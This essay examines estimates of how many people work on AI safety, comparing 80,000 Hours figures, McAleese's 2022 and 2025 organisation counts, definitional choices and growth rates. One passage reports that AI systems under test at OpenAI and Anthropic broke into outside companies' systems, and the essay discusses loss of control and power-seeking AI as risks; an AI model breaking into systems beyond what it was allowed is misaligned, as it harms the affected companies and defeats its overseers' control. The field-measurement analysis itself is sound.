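# How many people work full time on AI safety, what they work on, and how that compares with the size of the problem

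## What is being counted, and why people count it

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety worldwide range from about 400 to a few thousand. The low figure was published in early 2023 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*. In 2025 a count of staff at AI safety organisations came to about 1,100. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, cites that count but suspects it is too low, and prefers "a few thousand people". The field clearly grew between early 2023 and 2026, which explains some of the range. But the two later figures are for nearly the same time and still differ by a factor of two or more, and they use different definitions of who works on AI safety.

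### The terms

In most of these counts, AI safety means work to prevent catastrophic harm from highly capable AI. The harm could come through misalignment (a system pursues goals its makers did not intend), misuse (someone uses a system to build a weapon, say) or loss of control (people can no longer correct the system or switch it off). The most extreme danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) counted only work that aimed to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and excluded work on self-driving cars or biased algorithms.

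AI ethics is research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. AI safety and AI ethics both took shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and ethics developed around principles like fairness, transparency and accountability, with its own conferences. The two communities seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that over 80% of collaborations are within a single community.

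Much work fits neither the safety label nor the ethics label. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted conference papers by subject and put research on the robustness of narrow models in a separate class, so a paper on making a medical image classifier more dependable counted as neither. Silva and Oduro call their definitions the main design decision of the analysis, and the same seems true of headcounts.

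In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject the narrow usage. They count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, including research on bias and privacy. They grant that people in the field often talk as if only catastrophes from future systems count, but they think this is a consequential mistake, because a discipline's boundary affects whom the public treats as an expert and which research is taken seriously. Their definition may well be the better one for a discipline, but it is a poor one for counting the people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe, since many of those counted would be doing other work.

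Most comparisons set safety work against capability work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable. The size of the capability workforce depends just as much on who is counted. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, counted about 519,000 AI development workers in the United States in March 2026, meaning people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. This was well below earlier counts because CSET left out people who only use AI tools in other jobs. It is still a broad proxy for capability work, since it includes engineers who deploy chatbots at banks and, presumably, some safety engineers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the number of capability researchers above 100,000 in 2022. McAleese thought the true figure was far lower because he would count only people who advance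 the state of the art.

Technical AI safety work is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual research on making AI systems safe. Non-technical work covers policy, governance, strategy and advocacy. The usual unit for counting workers is the full-time equivalent (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people who each work twenty hours a week count as one.

### Four choices behind a count

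Suppose a researcher at a large AI company trains language models and spends a third of the week on alignment training, which means getting the model to do what people intend. A count based on time would include this person as a third of a full-time equivalent (FTE). A count of only full-time safety staff would include zero. A count of employees at listed safety organisations would also include zero, unless the company is on the list, in which case the result depends on how many of its staff are assigned to safety. That third of the week may not be safety work at all. 80,000 Hours concedes in a footnote to its profile *Loss of control* that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may make systems more useful as well as safer, and that the market might pay for them anyway. If there were 3,000 such researchers, they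 would add either nothing or 1,000 FTEs, which would nearly double the 2025 count.

The choice that affects the count most is which risks to include. For its 2023 figure, 80,000 Hours counted only time spent on potentially existential risks, and left out ethics and broader safety work even where it might help indirectly. Qureshi's figure of a few thousand covers people focused on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Loss of control is one of several risks included in that figure.

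Counts also differ in which roles they include. McAleese used "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, including engineers and analysts, and his catch-all row of 80 people included doctoral students and participants in training programmes. 80,000 Hours excluded people who were still building skills for a later job. It also left support staff out of its count of 400. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that another 800 people worked in such complementary roles, and adding them would have tripled the total.

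The easiest way to count AI safety workers is to list dedicated safety organisations, meaning bodies or teams whose stated purpose is AI safety, and add up their staff. This misses people who do the same work under another name, which is why Qureshi thinks 1,100 may be an undercount. It can also overcount, because many institutes do safety work alongside other things. McAleese entered ten people for CSET in 2022, and a reader replied that well under ten of its researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept the ten because CSET published a lot and about half of that year's output concerned AI governance, so the figure was partly based on publications rather than people. Some counts cover only the AI companies. Olson (2026) took this approach in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* and wrote that the people focused on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

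The remaining choice is how to count part-time work. McAleese said he wanted to measure research capacity in FTEs, but he counted only people who worked on safety full time, so his total excludes the language-model researcher above. This hardly matters for a field made up of small institutes, but it matters a lot once universities and large companies do much of the work, because researchers there commonly work on several subjects.

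One commenter on the 80,000 Hours estimate objected to making such a count at all. Researchers do not know which work reduces existential risk most, the commenter wrote, and counting only those who work on it "directly" leaves out many others whose work is technically indistinguishable. Telling these people that they do not count could also put them off just as concern was spreading. Whether it would is a matter of judgement, but the point about indistinguishable work is harder to answer. If two people run the same experiment and just one of them has extinction in mind, they can be separated only by counting according to purpose rather than content.

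### Why the number matters

Most of the people who make these counts want to know where one more person, or one more grant, would do the most good. 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, breaks that question into parts. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further into a form with numbers. The good that one extra person does is the product of three terms:

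- Scale: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Tractability: what fraction of the problem people would solve if they doubled the effort on it.
- Neglectedness: how large an increase in effort one extra person represents.

(80,000 Hours says "solvability" where others say tractability, and "scale" where others say importance, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *three factor framework for focus area selection* points out.)

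People count the workers in a field to judge how neglected it is. A newcomer adds 0.25% to the effort in a field of 400 people, but only 0.025% in a field of 4,000. Neglectedness matters on the assumption that returns diminish, because people take the best opportunities first and leave less for later arrivals to do. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of a field produces about the same amount of progress, whether it takes 100 more people or 10,000.

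80,000 Hours simplifies the arithmetic by scoring each term on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adding the scores. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, one with 1,000 gets 6, and one with 10,000 gets 4. Suppose, for illustration, that solving the problem of AI risk would lower the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, and that doubling the field would solve a tenth of the problem. Doubling the field would then lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and the credit for that would be divided among the people who joined.

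| People in the field | What one more person adds to the effort | Neglectedness score | Cut in extinction risk per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25% | 6.8 | 0.0025 percentage points |
| 1,100 | 0.09% | 5.9 | 0.0009 percentage points |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 5.0 | 0.0003 percentage points |

So the value of one more person differs by a factor of seven or eight depending on whether we use the lowest estimate or a middling reading of "a few thousand". That difference matters to someone choosing between careers, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about scale. *Loss of control*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers for the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Anyone who doubts that AI risk deserves more people has more room to dispute that probability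 than the headcount.

The framework also has pitfalls, several of which 80,000 Hours itself describes. Narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as "combating malaria" does beside "global health", so a motivated person can make a problem look more or less urgent by changing its definition. Using one definition throughout protects against this, because the scale and the headcount then describe the same problem. People who count AI safety workers do not always do so. The *Loss of control* profile argues that the danger of AI systems seizing power is neglected, and cites a figure of a few thousand people while noting that not all of them work on that danger. It does not give the smaller number who do, so the problem looks less neglected than it is. Comparing the 400 people of 2023 with every harm that AI might do would make the problem look more neglected than it is.

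Indirect effort also complicates the count. Most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, and very little from the few institutes that study ageing as such. 80,000 Hours therefore usually counts only direct effort and adjusts for indirect effort in the tractability score, because doubling direct effort solves less of a problem when others are already doing much of the useful work for their own reasons. The adjustment could be large for AI safety, since AI companies have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions and do not embarrass them. Anyone who uses a strict definition that keeps the headcount low should therefore also accept a lower tractability score, which is easy to forget.

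Neglectedness is a useful sign only if other people are staying away for bad reasons, such as placing little value on future generations. The number may instead be small because nobody knows how to make progress, which would be a reason for caution.

### Near-term and long-term

Choosing one definition and keeping to it means saying which problem is at issue, and for years the usual shorthand was to call AI ethics "near-term" and AI safety "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed how much the shorthand hides. One writer they quote defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise when AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions that such usage runs together, each of them a spectrum:

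- Capabilities: whether the research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether the issues are well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether it takes in harms of every size or gives priority to the very large ones.

People most often miss the distinction between capabilities and impacts. An algorithm in use today might entrench an injustice so firmly that later generations cannot undo it, and applications that rely on large amounts of data are already changing what people expect of privacy. These are near-term capabilities with long-term impacts, so researchers who study them don't fit neatly into a split between near-term and long-term work. Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own work in roughly this category. They placed the Centre for the Governance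 of AI at long-term impacts across all capabilities, from current systems to very advanced ones. McAleese later included the centre in his count, with ten people.

The certainty and extremity of the harms have more to do with why people choose their subject. The largest possible harms tend to be the least understood, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between certainty and extremity drives much of the division between the camps. Talk of timescales hides this tension. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was already important and feasible.

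Moral views also influence what people work on. Someone who believes that the worst-off people alive today should be helped first will probably work on fairness, whatever they expect of future AI.

Whether someone belongs in the headcount depends on how extreme the harm they work on could be. McAleese described his subject as the long-term impact of AI, but his test was existential risk, which is defined by how bad an outcome could be and not by when it might happen. This distinction matters more now than it did in 2020, when loss of control still sounded like a question about machines that nobody had built. 80,000 Hours notes in *Loss of control* that by 2026, AI systems under test at both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside companies. A researcher who investigates those break-ins is studying current systems and harm that has already happened. That is near-term work,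 but it belongs in a count of AI safety because of how bad the same behaviour could be in a more capable system.

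## The 80,000 Hours estimate: from 300 people to "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours has given three figures for the size of the field since 2022, the first two from Benjamin Hilton. His profile of AI risk, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated in August 2022 that about 300 people were working directly on the problem, two thirds of them in technical research. The 90% confidence interval was around 100 to around 1,500. On 19 December 2022 the charity changed the figure on its website to 400. A month later, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) explained the new estimate, which had an interval of 200 to 1,000.

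According to Hilton, 400 was a better estimate of much the same group of people, not a sign that the field had grown by a third in four months. He had spent three or four hours on the first figure and about two days on the second. The estimate for technical work rose from 200 people (two thirds of 300) to 300 (three quarters of 400), while the estimate for strategy, governance and advocacy stayed at about 100.

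### How Hilton reached 400

Both figures drew on AI Watch, a website that lists people and organisations working on AI safety. Issa Rice built it with data from three other contributors, including Vipul Naik, who also paid part of the cost. The funding has mostly gone towards updating existing organisations' entries and adding some new organisations from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. So the site could easily be missing a university group with no ties to that movement.

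For each organisation in AI Watch, Hilton looked at the total number of staff listed, the number listed for 2022 and the number of researchers. He then judged how many FTEs went into reducing existential risk from AI. AI Watch doesn't record hours, so he relied on his impression of each organisation to account for part-time work. He made no separate correction for gaps in the data. He warned that the result would be too low if AI Watch lacked data on some organisations, and too high if it listed people twice or included people who had left the field.

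His rules about whom to include were strict. Besides people still in training, he left out engineers who build systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use them. He also left out people working on neighbouring problems, such as preventing war between great powers or improving how institutions make decisions. He told a reader in 2022 that he had not counted the time he spent writing the profile.

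For the revision, Hilton added two other estimates. The first, by the researcher Gavin Leech, combined a list of organisations with a share of academic computer science. Hilton adjusted that share to fit his own definitions and added a similar allowance for academics outside computer science. The second was McAleese's 2022 list of organisations, in which Hilton changed a few categories.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) | Sum of the two means |
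|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. A single high estimate raises it less than it raises an ordinary average, which here would have been about 460. The bottom row rounds to the published result of about 400 people, three quarters of them technical.

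To combine the intervals, Hilton assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning it was about as likely to be twice the true figure as half of it. This is why the published range stretches further above 400 than below it. The range is wide partly because the inputs are uncertain, with the top of each interval between five and fifteen times the bottom. Averaging helps only if the errors are independent. If they were, the three estimates would combine to a range of very roughly 260 to 700. The published range of 200 to 1,000 is more cautious, and I think rightly so, given how much the inputs have in common. Two of them are lists of organisations, and one person decided what counted as relevant in all three. Hilton hoped that his mistakes would roughly cancel out. Random mistakes may well cancel, but both lists leave out any researcher who doesn't belong to a listed organisation.

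Leech's technical figure is two to three times as high as the others, probably because it includes academics. If so, the disagreement is more about whether university research counts than about how many people work at a given institute. In 2022 Hilton thought ambiguities about whom to include mattered much less than errors in the data, but the inputs he used a few months later make that doubtful.

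The figure of 800 people in complementary roles is much weaker. Hilton took the organisations for which AI Watch had enough data, calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at each, and applied the average ratio to the whole field. The mean was 770, but the 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate gives little idea of how many support staff there are.

### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who led a group at Cambridge, was the commenter who objected that much of the work Hilton excluded is technically indistinguishable from the work he counted. Krueger worried mainly that publicly emphasizing how few people work "directly" on existential risk would encourage an us-against-them attitude. He added that the little agreement about which work helps most probably comes partly from the community being insular. He did not want to drop the distinction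 altogether, but he wanted clearer ideas about which work helps most with existential safety, wider agreement on them outside the community, and incentives for people to focus explicitly on that work.

Hilton's inputs allow a rough test of the point about indistinguishable work. Leech's method counts academics by how relevant their research is, regardless of who employs them, and gives 580 technical FTEs, compared with 196 from AI Watch. If Leech's figure is right, AI Watch misses about two thirds of the technical field, which is a serious omission in a description of who works on AI safety.

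It does less to weaken the claim that the problem is neglected. On the charity's scale, where a factor of ten is worth two points, tripling the technical field lowers the neglectedness score by about one point. Even the top of the Leech interval, some 1,850 technical FTEs, would be a small research field. Hilton blended two kinds of estimate, about 350 people at known organisations and about 680 with academic work included, into one number. He could have answered this part of the objection by publishing them side by side.

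Krueger's remark about insularity also has some merit. When a reader asked in 2022 why there were still only 300 people, Hilton answered that the 300 were probably just a subset of effective altruists. That may have been true, but a database that adds new organisations mainly from effective altruism would give the same impression even if it weren't.

*PSA*, an essay on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), defines direct work much more narrowly than Hilton did. It says almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, and it classes policy, risk assessments, capability evaluations and research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned as indirect work. That definition would exclude many of Hilton's 400. The number of people doing "direct" work can therefore range from almost nobody to well over a thousand, depending on one's theory of what will help, which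 supports Krueger's point about the lack of agreement.

It is much harder to test whether such counts put people off. Hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement in 2023 calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, so the counts did not stop concern from spreading. There is no way to tell whether it would have spread faster without them.

### The old figures in circulation

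People who repeated these numbers often left out the uncertainty. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people doing capability research, a ratio of about 1 to 300. The 300 matches both Hilton's original total, which included policy staff, and the technical part of his later 400. If the essay used the original total, his interval of 100 to 1,500 means the ratio could be anywhere between about 1 to 67 and 1 to 1,000.

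The profile that gave both figures stayed in place until 2025, so anyone who cited its figure of 400 in 2024 was using a count from 2022. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) arrived at a total of 1,100 for 2025, up from the 400 he had counted in 2022.

The current 80,000 Hours profile still uses the estimate of about 300 people from 2022. It says the number has clearly grown a lot since then and cites the 1,100 figure. But Hilton revised the estimate to 400 before the end of 2022 and said that the difference was not growth. The field grew by a factor of 3.7 starting from 300, or 2.75 starting from 400, so using the older estimate overstates the growth factor by a third.

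### Where "a few thousand" comes from

80,000 Hours introduced its current figure, "a few thousand", in a new set of articles. *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025) announced the replacement for Hilton's profile in October 2025. By 24 February 2026, the figure was in Qureshi's broader article on the problems AI could create, and *Loss of control* now gives it too.

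Qureshi starts with the 1,100 people at self-described safety organisations and uses judgement to reach an estimate of a few thousand, without giving a calculation, an interval or a split between technical and policy work. Hilton's estimate of 400 was rough, but readers could break it into its parts and recalculate it, which they can't do with the newer figure.

A reader who remembered 80,000 Hours giving a figure of 200 in about 2021 asked Todd whether anyone had counted people by type of risk, such as misalignment or misuse. Todd replied that the charity had commissioned more recent estimates from a superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong track record) but had not published them. From what he knew of the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people work on misalignment, rather than tens of thousands, and he thought many of the other key risks get less attention.

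His answer doesn't quite fit the profile. If a few thousand people cover all the major risks from AI, and thousands work on misalignment alone, few can be left to work on misuse, seizures of power by small groups and everything else. That could be right, but both figures are too imprecise to show it.

If "a few thousand" means 3,000, growth and a wider definition contributed about equally to the 7.5-fold rise from 400. McAleese counted organisations both times, and his totals rose by a factor of 2.75, from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Getting from 1,100 to 3,000 takes another factor of 2.7, and very little of that can be growth, because Qureshi wrote only about five months after McAleese's 2025 count. Growth accounts for more of the rise if the true figure is 2,000, and less if it is 5,000.

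We can also compare two broad counts. Hilton's version of the Leech estimate, which included academics, came to 680 in 2022. An increase from 680 to 3,000 is a factor of 4.4, which would mean that growth accounts for the larger part of the rise. I would not rely on this much, given how uncertain the 680 is. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the field has grown roughly three- or fourfold since 2022, if 3,000 is about right.

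The definition may also have widened in ways unrelated to universities. Hilton estimated full-time equivalents, whereas Qureshi's figure is for people who focus on these risks. Hilton also excluded work on preventing war between great powers. Qureshi's list of dangers from advanced AI includes such a war, seizures of power by small groups, and the question of how to live alongside AI systems whose welfare may matter. The total may now include some people who work on those problems.

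It is also unclear whether "a few thousand" includes operations managers and other support staff. If it does, the right baseline for 2022 is 1,200, the sum of Hilton's two figures, and a rise to 3,000 is an increase by a factor of only 2.5.

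## A count of organisations: about 1,100 people in 2025

Qureshi's "few thousand" starts from Stephen McAleese's total of about 1,100 people, published in September 2025 in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find and estimated the number of FTEs at each, as he had done in 2022. Both lists are public, so readers can change any entry they disagree with and recalculate the total. This is worth doing because the growth rates people calculate from the totals depend on a handful of choices.

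### How McAleese made the count

McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, gave him further data. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and staff publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of staff. Where only some of the staff work on safety, as at many policy institutes, he also guessed what fraction do.

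He reports 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49, but his tables give slightly different figures. The 69 rows of the technical table add up to 629 FTEs, not the 645 shown at the bottom, which is left over from an earlier version that listed Apart Research twice. Three of the 69 organisations closed in 2024, and subtracting their 25 FTEs leaves 604 at 66 organisations. The 45 rows of the non-technical table add up to 489 FTEs. The total is about 1,100 either way.

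### Who is on the lists

McAleese assigned each technical organisation to one research area. The active ones add up as follows:

| Research area | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 | Google DeepMind 30, Apart Research 30 |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15 |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
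| Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI 15 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | David Krueger's group 15 |
| AI security | 21 | Palisade Research 6, Realm Labs 6 |
| AI control | 11 | Redwood Research 10 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research 5 |
| Everything else | 41 | Vincent Conitzer's group 8 |

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model, and evaluation bodies test what models can do and how they behave. Miscellaneous research, language-model safety and interpretability are the three largest areas by number of organisations, as McAleese says. McAleese also names them as the three largest by FTEs, but the three evaluation bodies have more FTEs than the fourteen groups working on language models.

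The breakdown by area is rough because the count assigns each organisation to only one area. All 40 people counted at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, and they make up a third of that area. All 30 at Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous, although McAleese told a reader that the company's interpretability team was one of the teams he had in mind.

Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, has almost disappeared from the list, with eight people remaining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in the table, had ten people in this area until 2024. It is now listed as non-technical, with five people doing advocacy. The Alignment Research Center has another four theorists. Someone who thinks only theory will help with systems much more capable than today's would therefore count about twelve people in the technical field,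 plus any theorists the list misses.

In the technical field, sixteen of the rows are academic groups or single professors, with about 130 FTEs in total, compared with 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Another 78 FTEs are at four organisations that mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work: Apart Research, MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety. It isn't clear whether those 78 are researchers or the staff who run the programmes.

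The largest non-technical entries are the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40. The list also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which have 15 each and work mainly on AI's present harms. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge has 25, and a staff member there wrote that perhaps a quarter of its work relates to the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese accepted that his figure might be too high. Removing AI Now, Ada Lovelace and three quarters of the Leverhulme Centre would cut about 50 FTEs, a tenth of the non-technical total.

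### How much judgement goes into an entry

Readers' corrections to the 2022 list changed some entries substantially. The first version of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gave a non-technical total of 93. One reader checked it row by row and thought 55 was more accurate. McAleese deleted two organisations, listed with 15 people between them, that turned out to have no full-time researchers in this area. He cut the research group Epoch AI from ten people to four, after one reader had put it at about three and another at five or more. He also added organisations that readers said he had missed, which brought the final total to 86.

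McAleese first entered ten people for the Leverhulme Centre in that list. The same reader pointed out that the centre's AI page named five people, one of whom was already counted at another Cambridge centre and another of whom didn't seem to work on safety. McAleese lowered the figure to five and then to four. Three years later he entered 25, but if the centre's employee is right about the quarter, the figure should have been about six.

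The staff count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, went from 30 to 25 in 2022 and to ten in 2025. One of its researchers then told McAleese that ten was a major undercount and that about 18 was right. The table therefore shows the centre shrinking by more than half in three years, but much of that fall was probably a mistake.

Errors like these partly cancel when they go in different directions. For 2022 McAleese gave each entry a 95% interval, then added up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds to get a range of 99 to 558 for the technical field. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because it assumes they all go in the same direction. Combining the intervals as independent errors gives roughly 200 to 375. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the catch-all row "Other". He first counted 50 authors from the Alignment Forum,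 a website for alignment research. After a reader noticed that about half of the leading authors worked at organisations already on the list, he looked up every author from the previous six months by hand and arrived at 80.

The 2025 count has no intervals and no "Other" row. It lists two people who work alone but leaves out the rest, though people working alone made up 29% of the technical field in 2022.

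### Growth since 2022

The technical field grew from about 300 FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or 26% a year. The non-technical field went from about 100 to about 500, which would be 71% a year. But the 2022 and 2025 lists don't cover all the same organisations, and McAleese's founding dates can be used to separate new organisations from older ones he added later.

| | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
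|---|---|---|
| **2022 list** | **277** | **86** |
| Named organisations | 197 | 76 |
| "Other" | 80 | 10 |
| **2025 list, active organisations** | **604** | **489** |
| Also on the 2022 list | 223 | 166 |
| Existed by 2022 but not on the 2022 list | 143 | 128 |
| Began in 2023 or later | 238 | 195 |

(This treats Conitzer's group as the cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that was on the 2022 list.)

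The technical organisations that McAleese named in 2022 have hardly grown as a group. Anthropic and Apart Research added people, but several others closed or shrank. Most of the field's growth came from new organisations, such as the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Goodfire.

The 128 non-technical FTEs at older organisations make up nearly a third of the rise in non-technical FTEs. Some of these organisations do advocacy, which the 2022 list mostly left out because it was a list of researchers. Others, such as AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, were well outside its definition of AI safety.

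If McAleese had included all these older organisations in 2022 at their 2025 size, his total, excluding the "Other" rows, would have grown from 544 FTEs to 1,093, or 26% a year. Technical work would have grown by 21% a year and non-technical work by 34%. These rates are probably too low, since many of the organisations must have been smaller in 2022. The field as he defines it has therefore grown by a factor of between 2 and 2.75, the increase his rounded totals suggest.

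McAleese's own growth rates, from curves fitted to the years 2010 to 2025, are 21% a year for technical FTEs, 24% for technical organisations and about 30% for non-technical work. He had no staff numbers for earlier years, so he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow.

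One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, whereas the table implies 56, more than half of them at DeepMind. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Growth from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 would be 35% a year. Todd had guessed that there were about 30 as late as 2017, which would make it 46%. Both starting figures come from memory and will have missed some researchers too, but they suggest that the number grew faster than the table implies.

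The 30% growth rate for non-technical work can't apply to every year, because McAleese fitted a straight line. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage growth keeps falling. He doesn't explain where the 30% comes from. It matches the average annual growth from ten FTEs in 2010 to 500 in 2025, but the ten FTEs that his method assigns to 2010 are DeepMind's governance staff, who are very unlikely to have been there in the company's first year.

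A second estimate comes from MATS. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by a founder in the field, says that the number of researchers deployed grows by 25% a year, while applications from would-be fellows grow by 80%. The 25% figure is close to McAleese's 26%, although the two are not fully independent because McAleese used data from MATS.

In 2022 McAleese projected that technical staff would grow 28% a year and reach 1,000 by 2028. His projection for 2025 from the same model was 484, and his new list was a quarter higher. If the number of technical staff on his list grows 21% to 26% a year, it will pass 1,000 between late 2027 and mid-2028. A reader of the 2025 count thought growth was already slowing. McAleese replied that the count stopped in September, so it left out organisations that would open later in the year. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If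 growth has continued at 26%, there would be about 1,450 people by his definition in December 2026.

Whether twice as many people do twice as much research is another matter. McAleese first used Price's law, which holds that half of a field's output comes from the square root of its members, or 20 people out of 400. After readers corrected him he switched to Lotka's law, under which the number of people who publish *X* pieces is

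*Y* = *C* / *X*ⁿ

where *C* is the number who publish just one. On the Alignment Forum *C* was about 80 over six months, and *n* = 2.3 fitted best, which gives about 16 people with two posts and six with three. Doubling *C* doubles every one of these groups, and so it doubles the number of posts. But this follows directly from the formula, which assumes that newcomers are as productive as the people already there. McAleese himself noted that more posts need not mean faster progress, which also requires problems that people can split up and work on in parallel.

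### The people the list misses

The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI also objected that the list leaves out academics who do safety research without calling it that, some of them full time. They expected these academics to outnumber the people at safety organisations who do other work. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at organisations as a proxy for the field.

The same reader named Chinese groups as a clear gap. The technical table lists one, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with ten people. Another commenter said dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing, and McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones they named. A search that starts from English-language websites and a network of organisations around MATS is likely to miss groups in China and academics who publish under other labels, so these omissions probably don't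 cancel out.

The figures for the large companies also surprised readers. One said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. McAleese said he had tried to count only teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and had estimated their size partly from their research agendas and publications. He accepted that his figures could be too low, because the companies had grown quickly and many of their staff work on safety some of the time. The non-technical table lists governance staff at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

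One commenter tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people had done technical safety research in 2016, but his 2025 figures implied more than 100 for that same year. The commenter suggested that, because the revisions always went upwards, McAleese was probably finding people who had already been in the field for years. If the pattern continued, the true number for 2025 would be 50% to 100% higher than his count.

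McAleese replied that the revision came partly from adding organisations and partly from a change in method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding, but in 2025 he assumed that its size had stayed constant, so the figure for 2016 is a poor test.

The founding dates allow a better estimate. The organisations that existed by 2022 but were missing from the list had 271 FTEs in 2025, or 75% of the 363 people he counted in 2022. The true omission was smaller, because these organisations have probably grown, some of their people may have been among the 80 in "Other", and a few were outside his definition, but it could easily have been 40% or 50%. Adding the same percentage to the 2025 count would bring the total to between 1,500 and 1,700, and adding the commenter's upper figure of 100% would bring it to 2,200. The lower end of Qureshi's "few thousand" is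 therefore plausible, but reaching 3,000 would require a larger undercount than the revisions suggest, or a wider definition.

### Staff at government institutes

Government institutes are easier to check, because some staff figures are available from other sources. McAleese recorded 75 FTEs, 50 of them technical, for the UK AI Security Institute, the largest organisation on his lists. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees.

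The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff on its website, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Another page on the site still lists "over 30 technical staff" beside a news item from December 2025, so a count based on websites could have used either figure. McAleese's figure of 50 may have been about right in September 2025, but it is too low now.

He entered ten for the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would gut the centre. A careers page that NIST (2026) updated on 30 September shows that at least two of the centre's teams, including the one that assesses frontier models, were not hiring, but it gives no headcount.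 The centre's budget for 2026 is about $10 million, according to The Star, while the British institute has £360 million in government backing. If each employee costs $200,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 50 people at most, and fewer once the centre has paid for computing. Ten may be too low, but the true number can't be large.

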